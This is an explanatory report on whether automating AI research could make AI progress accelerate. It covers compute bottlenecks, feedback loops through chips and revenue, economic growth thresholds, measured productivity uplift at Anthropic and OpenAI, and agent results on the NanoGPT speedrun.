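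In practice, developers keep adding chips. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Research effort can keep rising under a compute bottleneck if the supply of chips grows, but eventually it rises only as fast as that supply. If the elasticity is below one and AI labour is abundant, tripling experimental compute every year roughly triples research effort every year, and further improvements in AI labour add almost nothing.

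A leading developer's chip purchases can grow faster than world production only if the developer takes a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that continued scaling would require the overall build-out of AI computing to speed up, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

### Growth spurts

Bottlenecks can also arise inside the training process. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts in which AI improves one part of the process until the part it hasn't improved accounts for nearly all of the cost.

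In the earlier example, two parts each start with half of the compute. The table shows what happens as AI keeps doubling the efficiency of one of them.

| Efficiency of the improved part | Overall efficiency | Gain from the latest doubling | Share of compute that the improved part still uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 50% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 1.60 | 20% | 20% |
| 8 | 1.78 | 11% | 11% |
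| 16 | 1.88 | 6% | 6% |

Even if the AI system's performance at its task keeps doubling, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, overall efficiency can never exceed 2. A laboratory that measured only the improved part would still see acceleration long after overall progress had begun to slow.

A spurt can also end because the improved part reaches its own limit. A kernel, for example, cannot run faster than the hardware's peak speed. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much more, so a spurt based on them could last longer.

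Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many resources to test. If so, the early gains from automated research may come disproportionately from the kinds of work that reach their limits soonest, and a fast start would be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

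### The race between automation and bottlenecks

All of these limits depend on the bottleneck staying where it is. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't stop the acceleration if the share of automated tasks rises fast enough, because the same staff can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks.

Aghion and colleagues describe a similar race in the wider economy. Automation enlarges the part of the economy run by machines, but it also makes that part's products cheaper, which reduces their share of spending. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Machines eventually do almost all tasks, but only about a third of total income goes to their owners, because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. The economy still grows at a steady rate, so a bottleneck can remain expensive without stopping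 growth.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* applies the idea to AI research. In its model, better technology makes AI researchers more productive per chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, halving that share quadruples the maximum research output a fixed human staff can support. Each remaining human task gets twice the labour, and with half as many of them, these tasks hold back total output half as much.

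For the acceleration to continue, each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency must therefore make AI systems sufficiently more productive at research and automate enough of the remaining human tasks that people don't hold those systems back. How much is enough depends on the return to research. If the return is one, research effort must rise by more than 1 per cent, so at an elasticity of 0.5 the share of tasks that only people can do must fall by more than 0.5 per cent. By the time efficiency doubles, AI would have to take over at least 29 per cent of the tasks now left to people. If the return is only one half, it would have to take over at least half of them.

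This condition is demanding because it must hold for every doubling. If AI took over 29 per cent of the remaining tasks each time, people would be left with about a thousandth of their original tasks after 20 doublings. The calculation assumes that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, that staff can move freely to whatever remains, and that research doesn't create new work for people. If AI never learned to do some fixed share of the tasks, the limit would stop rising. Aghion and colleagues caution that economists don't yet know enough about how automation proceeds to predict whether it will outpace the constraint from the tasks left to people.

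The model also leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. A laboratory could automate all its human work fast enough to meet the condition and still have too few chips to test its ideas.

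## What do better chips and higher revenue add to the feedback?

The test for self-sustaining acceleration holds the number and quality of chips fixed. In practice both keep rising, partly because of AI. AI systems such as AlphaChip help to design better chips, which developers use to train better AI. Better AI also brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, data and research. These wider loops could sustain acceleration even if better algorithms alone couldn't.

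Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* further divides the hardware side into better chip technology and the production of more chips. It puts the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These are judgments based on qualitative arguments. A second factory of a known design doubles output without any new discovery, which is one reason to rank production highest, although factories are also the slowest part to expand.

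### Adding up the loops

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put all of these loops into one model. It starts from the total amount of work that AI systems can do, or AI labour:

AI labour = software efficiency × computing power per dollar × money invested in chips

Suppose AI labour rises by 1 per cent. The extra labour improves software if AI does some of the software research, and lets a dollar buy more computing power if AI does some of the hardware research. It also raises economic output, by producing goods and services and by improving technology in other industries, and higher output pays for more chips. All of these gains increase AI labour further, and growth becomes explosive if the further increases add up to more than the original 1 per cent.

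In general, each kind of research can help every other kind. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the test then uses a matrix that records how strongly each input speeds up the growth of each other input, and the matrix's largest eigenvalue (a measure of its overall strength) must exceed one. When all the loops run through a single pool of AI labour, the condition reduces to a sum:

a_S / d_S + a_H / d_H + a_G / (w × d_G) + a_P > 1

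- a_S, a_H and a_G are the shares of tasks that AI does in software research, hardware research and research in the rest of the economy
- a_P is the share of people's tasks that AI does in producing goods and services
- d_S, d_H and d_G are the difficulties of the three kinds of research, meaning the percentage fall in each researcher's contribution to growth when the technology improves by 1 per cent
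- w is labour's share of national income, about two-thirds

In the first term, 1 per cent more AI labour raises software research effort by a_S per cent, and in the long run this raises software efficiency by a_S / d_S per cent. The hardware term works the same way. The third term includes w because better technology raises output, and some of the extra output goes into ordinary machinery and buildings, which raise output again. The last term has no difficulty parameter because production needs no new ideas. The formula assumes that spending on chips grows in step with output.

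With difficulties of 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for the rest of the economy, the terms at full automation are 1, 5, 0.48 and 1. The table shows how much automation it takes for the terms to add up to one.

| Where AI does some of the tasks | Total at full automation | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| All research and production | 7.48 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 6 | 17% |
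| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% |
| Production only | 1 | 100% |
| Other research only | 0.48 | Never enough |

The arithmetic reproduces the paper's main results. Automating 13 per cent of the tasks in every sector, or 20 per cent of hardware research alone, is enough to reach the threshold, whereas fully automating software research only just reaches it. Hardware research supplies two-thirds of the total in the first row, so the 13 per cent figure depends mainly on the evidence about chips. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the same results, but says that automating hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating production. The formula gives five times, and ten is roughly the ratio between hardware research and research in the rest of the economy.

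Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks, which is below the threshold, would double the long-run growth rate of output. As the share of tasks automated goes from 8 to 12 per cent, the multiplier on growth from outside the loop rises almost fourfold.

### Why chips make such a difference

Economists who treat technology as a single stock of ideas get less dramatic results. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey they revised in 2025, give the following condition for an explosion:

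ξ / (1 − α) > β

Here ξ is the elasticity of technological progress with respect to capital, which includes AI, α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital, and β is the difficulty of finding new ideas. If machines do all the research, ξ is one. With α at about a third, as it is today, the left side is then 1.5, well below a β of 3.1. To reach the threshold, α would have to exceed 0.68, so machines would have to take over about half of the production work people do now.

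Without software and hardware, the formula for the combined loops gives the same answer. Full automation of research contributes 0.48, so production must contribute the remaining 0.52. The two models therefore give the same result for the general economy. The much lower thresholds come from treating chips and software as separate technologies whose improvement directly increases the supply of AI researchers.

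Research automation could still bring a large temporary acceleration without passing the threshold. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. In their model, automating research while people remain essential to production raises long-run growth only by half, from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. But a sudden increase in research effort could speed up technological progress for some time before growth settled at that rate, and might lead to machines that automate production sooner.

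### The six-year explosion

Davidson and colleagues also simulate how soon an explosion might occur. They assume full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in the other sectors, with starting values based on recent trends in AI. The model's output becomes infinite within six years.

In the formula, full software automation contributes 1 to the loops. Automating 5 per cent of hardware research adds 0.25, and automating 5 per cent of production and other research adds 0.07, for a total of 1.32. At a difficulty of one, the extra AI researchers that better software provides exactly offset the rising difficulty of software research. The growth rate of software therefore rises in proportion to total computing power, which was already growing fast when the simulation began.

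The six-year result depends on AI replacing every input to software research, including experiments. Suppose instead that AI replaces only the labour, and that experimental compute has a weight of two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill estimated. In the long run, 1 per cent more computing power then raises software efficiency by 1.5 per cent and AI labour by 2.5 per cent. With 5 per cent automation elsewhere, this produces only 0.81 per cent more computing power. Each round of feedback is smaller than the last, so there is no explosion. The calculation assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the computing power that experiments require, which Davidson disputes.

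The speed is uncertain even if the loops exceed one. Trammell and Korinek point out that past growth rates can't show whether the productivity of research effort and the difficulty of finding ideas are both high or both low. If both values were half as large, the threshold would be the same, but the growth rate would respond half as strongly to the same increase in AI labour, and an explosion would take longer. Both could be low because some experiments have to follow one another, so ten times as many researchers can't make discoveries ten times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises this possibility for AI research.

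### How far the low thresholds can be trusted

The 13 per cent threshold requires an elasticity of substitution of one between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do. Suppose AI does 13 per cent of the tasks in a field and AI labour becomes a thousand times more abundant. With an elasticity of one, the field's output rises about 2.5-fold, and adding more AI labour would keep raising it without limit. With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise by more than 15 per cent. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that such bottlenecks are important, and their reply about fast automation works only if AI keeps taking over new tasks instead of staying at 13 per cent.

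The chip estimate, which compares chip density with the number of researchers, is also uncertain. Trammell and Korinek note that it is valid only if the industry gained nothing from advances elsewhere. If better lasers, materials and software from other industries helped, the estimate overstates what semiconductor researchers achieved by themselves, and automating their work would have a smaller effect. The estimate also measures density rather than the computing power an AI developer gets for a dollar. The next table shows the effect of higher values for hardware, with everything else unchanged.

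| Difficulty of hardware research | Automation needed in every sector | Total in the six-year scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 1.17 |
| 1 | 29% | 1.12 |
| 3.1 | 36% | 1.09 |

At a difficulty of 1, the same as for software, the threshold more than doubles. The six-year scenario stays above one in every row because full software automation alone is enough to reach one. But Davidson and colleagues say an explosion could take many decades if the loops only just pass the threshold.

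Hardware also responds much more slowly than software, because manufacturers have to make the new chips and sometimes build a new factory first. Like other delays, this limits how quickly growth can accelerate.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI and the world economy, includes this friction. Its first part turns investment into effective compute, which combines the quantity of hardware with the efficiency of algorithms. The second determines which tasks that compute can automate and how many AI workers are available for them. The third calculates the resulting output, part of which pays for more AI. The model adds a cost for increasing the stock of chips or other capital quickly. It can also limit computation based on the energy required and the heat released.

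GATE calculates how much a planner would invest to give people the most valuable consumption over time, rather than assuming that chip spending keeps pace with output. The basic version gives this planner perfect foresight, which real investors lack. An optional setting makes the planner uncertain about what AI will be able to do, which would probably reduce investment. GATE leaves out research outside AI, so it omits the third term of the formula, and it doesn't model shortages of data. Epoch AI presents it as a tool for exploring assumptions.

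Output can't become infinite, so something must end the explosion before the date in the simulation. Trammell and Korinek consider two limits. Natural resources could become the bottleneck, though they now account for less than 5 per cent of income, and humanity's energy use is less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy reaching the Earth's surface. There may also be a finite number of useful technologies, in which case the difficulty of finding new ones must eventually rise without limit. Growth could still accelerate for a long time before either limit stopped it.

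### Revenue as part of the loop

The money loop can also operate inside a single company. Cunningham and colleagues interpret "output" in their model as either GDP or one AI firm's revenue, and think the second version is already happening. A company with a better model earns more, buys a larger training run and gets an even better model, even if nobody discovers a better algorithm.

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. By the end of October, its sales were running at about $81 billion a year, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* puts OpenAI's annual rate near $50 billion.

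Much of Anthropic's computing budget goes into building later systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. The same work took $1.2 billion a year earlier. This spending grew about fivefold while revenue grew 14-fold, so it fell from slightly more than the company's revenue to a little over a third of it. A formula in which chip spending rises in proportion to revenue would have overstated the increase over that year.

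Part of the reason is that Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it used in early 2026 reflect what it and its investors expected in 2024 and 2025. Recent revenue is leading to much larger orders. EconoTimes reports purchase and lease commitments of $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, with about half due by the end of 2030. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest compute contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, more than Anthropic's October revenue rate.

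These commitments assume that revenue will keep growing quickly. It rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $16.8 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from about 150 to 45 per cent. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* says demand for the company's products may be approaching saturation. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes part of the slowdown to unpopular Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI, and expects growth to recover.

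If competition was the cause, one company's revenue is a poor measure of the loop for the whole field. A customer who moves from Claude to GPT helps pay for OpenAI's next model instead of Anthropic's. Faster progress can also weaken the incentive to invest, because each model earns money only until a better one replaces it. Trammell and Korinek describe economic growth models in which this effect prevents a growth explosion. If innovations arrived ever faster, the time each had to repay its cost would shrink towards zero, and investors would stop funding them.

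A single company can buy more chips without raising their price much, but the whole industry can't. If every developer doubles its budget while the chip factories are full, much of the extra money goes into higher prices.

### Can spending keep outgrowing the economy?

Goldman Sachs expects worldwide investment in AI to reach about $1 trillion in 2026, or 0.9 per cent of world GDP, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Investment Eyed At $1 Trillion In 2026*. That would bring the total since 2022 to $1.8 trillion, with more than half of it invested in 2026. Growth on that scale can't last long, because if investment doubled every year while the world economy grew by 5 per cent, it would exceed a tenth of GDP in less than four years and all of it in a little over seven.

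Forecasters expect a slowdown well before then. Goldman Sachs projects that AI investment will rise to 1.4 per cent of world GDP by 2028. In the United States, it expects an increase from 1.8 to 2.8 per cent of GDP over the same period. Investment in earlier general-purpose technologies peaked at 2 to 5 per cent. The bank UBS estimates that the largest technology companies will spend more than $600 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, but that growth may peak in 2027. The Tribune's *Tech giants AI spending to exceed USD 1 trillion in 2027* adds that these companies' cash flows have weakened and that investors have become less eager to buy their bonds. In Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast*, Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warns that spending rising this fast could fall at a similar pace if demand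 disappoints.

Slower growth in spending would mean slower growth in computing power. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to Davidson and colleagues. Sales have grown more slowly, with Epoch AI estimating in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had doubled every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. Under Goldman Sachs's forecast, and assuming the same 5 per cent growth in the economy, investment rises by about 30 per cent a year until 2028. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, the traditional pace of improvement in chips, purchases of computing power then grow about 2.1-fold a year, falling to 1.7-fold once investment stops rising as a share of GDP.

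A loop below the threshold would pass this slowdown on to AI progress, because it only magnifies growth in outside inputs. To prevent the slowdown, AI would have to make chips improve faster or the economy grow faster. So far the second effect is hard to find. According to The Tribune, UBS calculates that spending on AI infrastructure added about 0.75 percentage points to American growth in the first half of 2026, but sees little clear evidence that AI has materially raised overall productivity. The added growth comes from building data centres and would disappear if construction stopped expanding. The model's loop requires the finished systems to raise output by doing useful work.

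## How much do AI tools speed up research inside the labs?

Research is the useful work inside an AI laboratory that matters most for the feedback. The usual measure of how much AI tools help is uplift, or how many times more a person produces with them than without them. Uplift is close to a direct measure of static complementarity, because it shows how much existing AI capability adds to an hour of a researcher's work. Estimates since 2025 range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they measure different things.

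### Trials with and without AI

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

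Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had expected AI to make them 24 per cent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. This error of about 40 percentage points may be the trial's most lasting result, because most later estimates of uplift rely on people's own judgement.

When METR (2025) ran an agent by itself on a few of the same tasks, its code often passed the automated tests but very rarely passed manual review. A developer who accepted such code would still have had a lot of work left, which may help explain the slowdown.

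METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Its February update (METR, 2026) reported that AI cut the original developers' time per task by 18 per cent, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

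METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. The timings became unreliable too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concluded that the data were only very weak evidence of how much AI helped, and began redesigning the study.

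The refusals show that developers value the tools, but not that the tools speed up their work, because developers in the first trial also valued the tools while being slowed down by them.

### Speed and value

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their tasks three times faster. Respondents' median estimates of how much more *value* they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording.

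AI can speed up researchers' tasks by more than it increases the value of their work, because people use it for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

For example, suppose the researcher used to spend 40 hours a week on core work, which AI doesn't speed up. She now spends 30 hours on it and 10 building dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. Without AI, the same output would have taken 130 hours, so she appears to work 3.25 times as fast. But she would never have spent 100 hours building them by hand. If the dashboards are worth as much to the project as 20 hours of core work, her week is now worth 50 hours of core work instead of 40, or only 1.25 times as much.

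Even the lower figures may be too high. METR recruited partly through its own contacts, and only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could check the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

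### Anthropic's code and staff estimates

AI companies have more direct records of their own work. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. If anything, 80 per cent is too low, because the company's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes files generated by other software.

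However, the share of code that Claude writes doesn't measure how much faster anyone works. An engineer may spend as long explaining and checking a change as they would once have spent writing it. Output per person is more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality. An engineer who replaces 100 clumsy lines with 20 good ones has improved the code but adds little to the count.

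Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most work like the dashboards. The company still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because of METR's findings about developers' estimates.

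METR had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. According to METR's review, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and a finer answer scale.

Some of Claude's work is hard to fit into any measure of uplift. Claude made at least 800 fixes to Anthropic's programming interface, and the engineer who oversaw them estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to that clean-up for four years, so counting four years of labour saved would be misleading. But the work had some value, because users got a more reliable service.

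The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls, which METR examined during its 11-week review. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company. Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

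### OpenAI's records of its agents

OpenAI mainly measures how often its coding agents, working without help, complete the tasks its researchers give them. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

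The rate varies greatly with the type of work. The next table shows five figures from the same study. Three come from OpenAI, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the other two, for technical questions and training environments.

| Task | Success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
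| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

The last row matters for the feedback because better code for running models lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips. Agents can monitor a training run fairly reliably, but they still often fail at improving this code, which is more consequential.

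An agent that fails more than half the time can still save time if briefing it and checking its work are quick. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and a researcher needs 20 minutes to brief the agent and check the result. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand. At a success rate of 23 per cent, the task takes 159 minutes on average, a speedup of 1.13 times. At 46 per cent, it takes 117 minutes, a speedup of 1.54 times. If briefing and checking take an hour, using the agent is slower than working by hand at the lower success rate, and the speedup at the higher rate is only 1.15 times.

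Checking an agent's work can be slow. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Researchers can skip most of the checking only when they trust the agent, which so far is realistic only for short tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from the companies' data that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests.

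The rise in success rates since March could also reflect a change in which tasks researchers delegate, as OpenAI warns. For example, suppose that agents succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring tasks and 25 per cent of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 20 to 60 per cent of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 36 to 57 per cent even though the agents haven't improved. Researchers who trust their agents more may instead give them harder tasks, which would hide some of the improvement.

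### More agents at work

OpenAI's researchers also use agents far more than they used to. OpenAI's September report defines an agent-workday as eight hours of running time. Until June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they supplied 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In October, the average researcher used 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). At peak times, about two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

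At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use cost about $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. For the heaviest tenth of users, the October figure was at least $23,000. These numbers measure research inputs, not output. A slow agent that fails repeatedly takes more hours and costs more than one that succeeds at once. The number of experiments per OpenAI researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had more chips to run them on.

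OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. If 60 people with agents can do as much as 100 without them, each person produces about 1.67 times as much with agents. That multiple is far below the estimates from Anthropic's staff and within the range of METR's survey.

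The compute answer is consistent with this figure. If labour and compute combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, the two answers imply the same uplift when compute has a weight of about 59 per cent, close to the two-thirds that Ho and Whitfill estimated. But respondents did not actually have to give up colleagues or chips, and answers to hypothetical questions can be erratic. When METR asked its respondents how much salary they would give up to keep AI tools for a month, the median answer was 29 per cent, but some offered more than their estimated pay.

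### Who has the ideas

Agents that finish nearly half of certain tasks may supply a much smaller share of the ideas. OpenAI asked researchers to identify who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers working on pre-training credited people with every idea they considered central, although models had helped carry out the ideas.

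GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November. Some pre-training researchers said they had developed ideas for it in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another had come up with the main idea alone, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named for either model.

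These accounts depend on memory and on how people assign credit. If an idea fails until an agent changes it, there's no obvious way to divide the credit between the researcher and the agent. The researchers also named only the ideas they considered central, so the accounts leave out many small improvements that may matter in total. Staff still think they are better than the agents at choosing what to investigate, though one had no confidence that this advantage would last.

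### From faster tasks to faster research

When AI speeds up one task, research as a whole speeds up by less, because researchers do many other things. Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it four times faster. A project that used to take 100 hours now takes 70, with 60 hours of other work and 10 of coding, so it is 1.43 times faster. The next table shows how the result depends on the share of time that AI affects.

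| Share of time spent on the task | Task becomes 2 times faster | 4 times faster | 8 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.43 | 1.54 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 2.5 | 3.33 | 5 |

Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it: when Claude began writing much more of the code, review became a bottleneck. Faster coding can even make other work take longer. If review takes 10 of the 60 hours of other work, and the extra code doubles that to 20, the project takes 80 hours and is only 1.25 times faster.

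The calculation can also be too pessimistic because it assumes that people keep doing research the same way. A researcher who once spent days choosing the most promising of five designs might now have agents build all five. AI would then have replaced some of the planning as well as the coding. METR similarly notes that its survey's questions about speed can miss valuable work that was impossible without AI.

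Even an accurate measure of researchers' uplift would overstate the gain in research effort, because research effort also depends on experimental compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is one, and labour has a weight of one-third (the value implied by Ho and Whitfill's estimate), making researchers 1.43 times as productive raises research effort by only about 13 per cent, and making them 12 times as productive raises it about 2.3-fold. The Anthropic staff's estimate of a twelvefold uplift is therefore easier to reconcile with a 1.9-fold pace of progress than it first seems, though this doesn't make the estimate reliable. The two figures also have different baselines, since staff compared themselves with people who have no AI, while METR compared recent progress with a period when Anthropic already used AI.

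Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research, but wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

### The effect of one more step in capability

Uplift compares today's tools with no tools, but the strength of the feedback depends on how much the next improvement adds, which can be very different. If coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time, doubling coding speed makes the whole project 25 per cent faster. A second doubling adds 14 per cent and a third only 8 per cent.

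A new model may instead help with work that the old one couldn't do. If planning experiments takes 20 of the 70 hours that the project now needs, a model that makes planning four times faster would cut the total to 55 hours, a speedup of 27 per cent. If the model only doubled the speed of coding again, the speedup would be 8 per cent. Researchers can't tell from a survey of current uplift which kind of improvement will come next.

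Repeated estimates are more useful, but so far they conflict. Respondents to METR's survey estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. That is a rise of 54 per cent in the first year and an expected 25 per cent in the second. At Anthropic, staff estimates tripled from 4 to 12 between March and October 2026, though the question in the company's March poll was more careful than the informal ones in October.

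Such increases also have causes other than better models. People get better at using agents, and their employers let them run more agents. At OpenAI, agents' running time per researcher grew 11-fold between May and October, so some of the gain over those months must have come from extra inference compute. To isolate the effect of capability, a laboratory would have to give similar researchers different models and equal compute. Staff might accept a few weeks with the previous model more readily than METR's developers accepted working without AI.

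The closest thing so far is another OpenAI poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer. They valued about two years of AI improvement more than the engineer's help, but the poll doesn't show how much more, or how much of that value came from the latest model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reported uplift that research productivity has risen by an average of about 9 per cent for each ECI point since coding agents appeared. The next point could add much less than that average if it only speeds up coding, or more if it improves the agents' choice of experiments.

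## What AI research can AI systems do without people?

Better agents would help research most if they could choose experiments as well as run them. Several groups have tested whether agents can do both by letting them work alone. The results depend heavily on how precisely people have defined the task. Agents do very well when a program can quickly score every attempt, but badly when they have to decide which results are worth pursuing.

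### Speeding up existing code

Anthropic's training-code test is the most tightly defined. Within a year, the speedup Claude achieved by rewriting the code rose from 3-fold to 52-fold. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old, so Claude only has to rewrite it, time it and try again. Anthropic considers the figures a fair comparison between models, but warns against treating them as speedups of real training, because the starting code left so much room for improvement.

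Agents improve code far less when people have already optimised it. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost of progress by agents and by people. It defines an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only below this budget.

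METR first estimated how much human labour progress takes. Two leading contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gained 9.8 per cent, and said they spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR also asked an AI model to estimate the effort behind other records, and settled on about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six models work alone for up to five days each, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run for model use and chips.

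The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their code again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which gave them expenditure horizons of $2,300 and $3,300. At METR's assumed wage, those amounts would pay for two or three days of one person's work. Making the agents cheaper wouldn't have raised their horizons much. People can achieve a 1.5 per cent gain for $3,750, so an agent that can't improve beyond 1.5 per cent can't have a horizon above $3,750, even if it costs nothing to run.

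The horizons do depend on the estimated cost of human work, which is very uncertain.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

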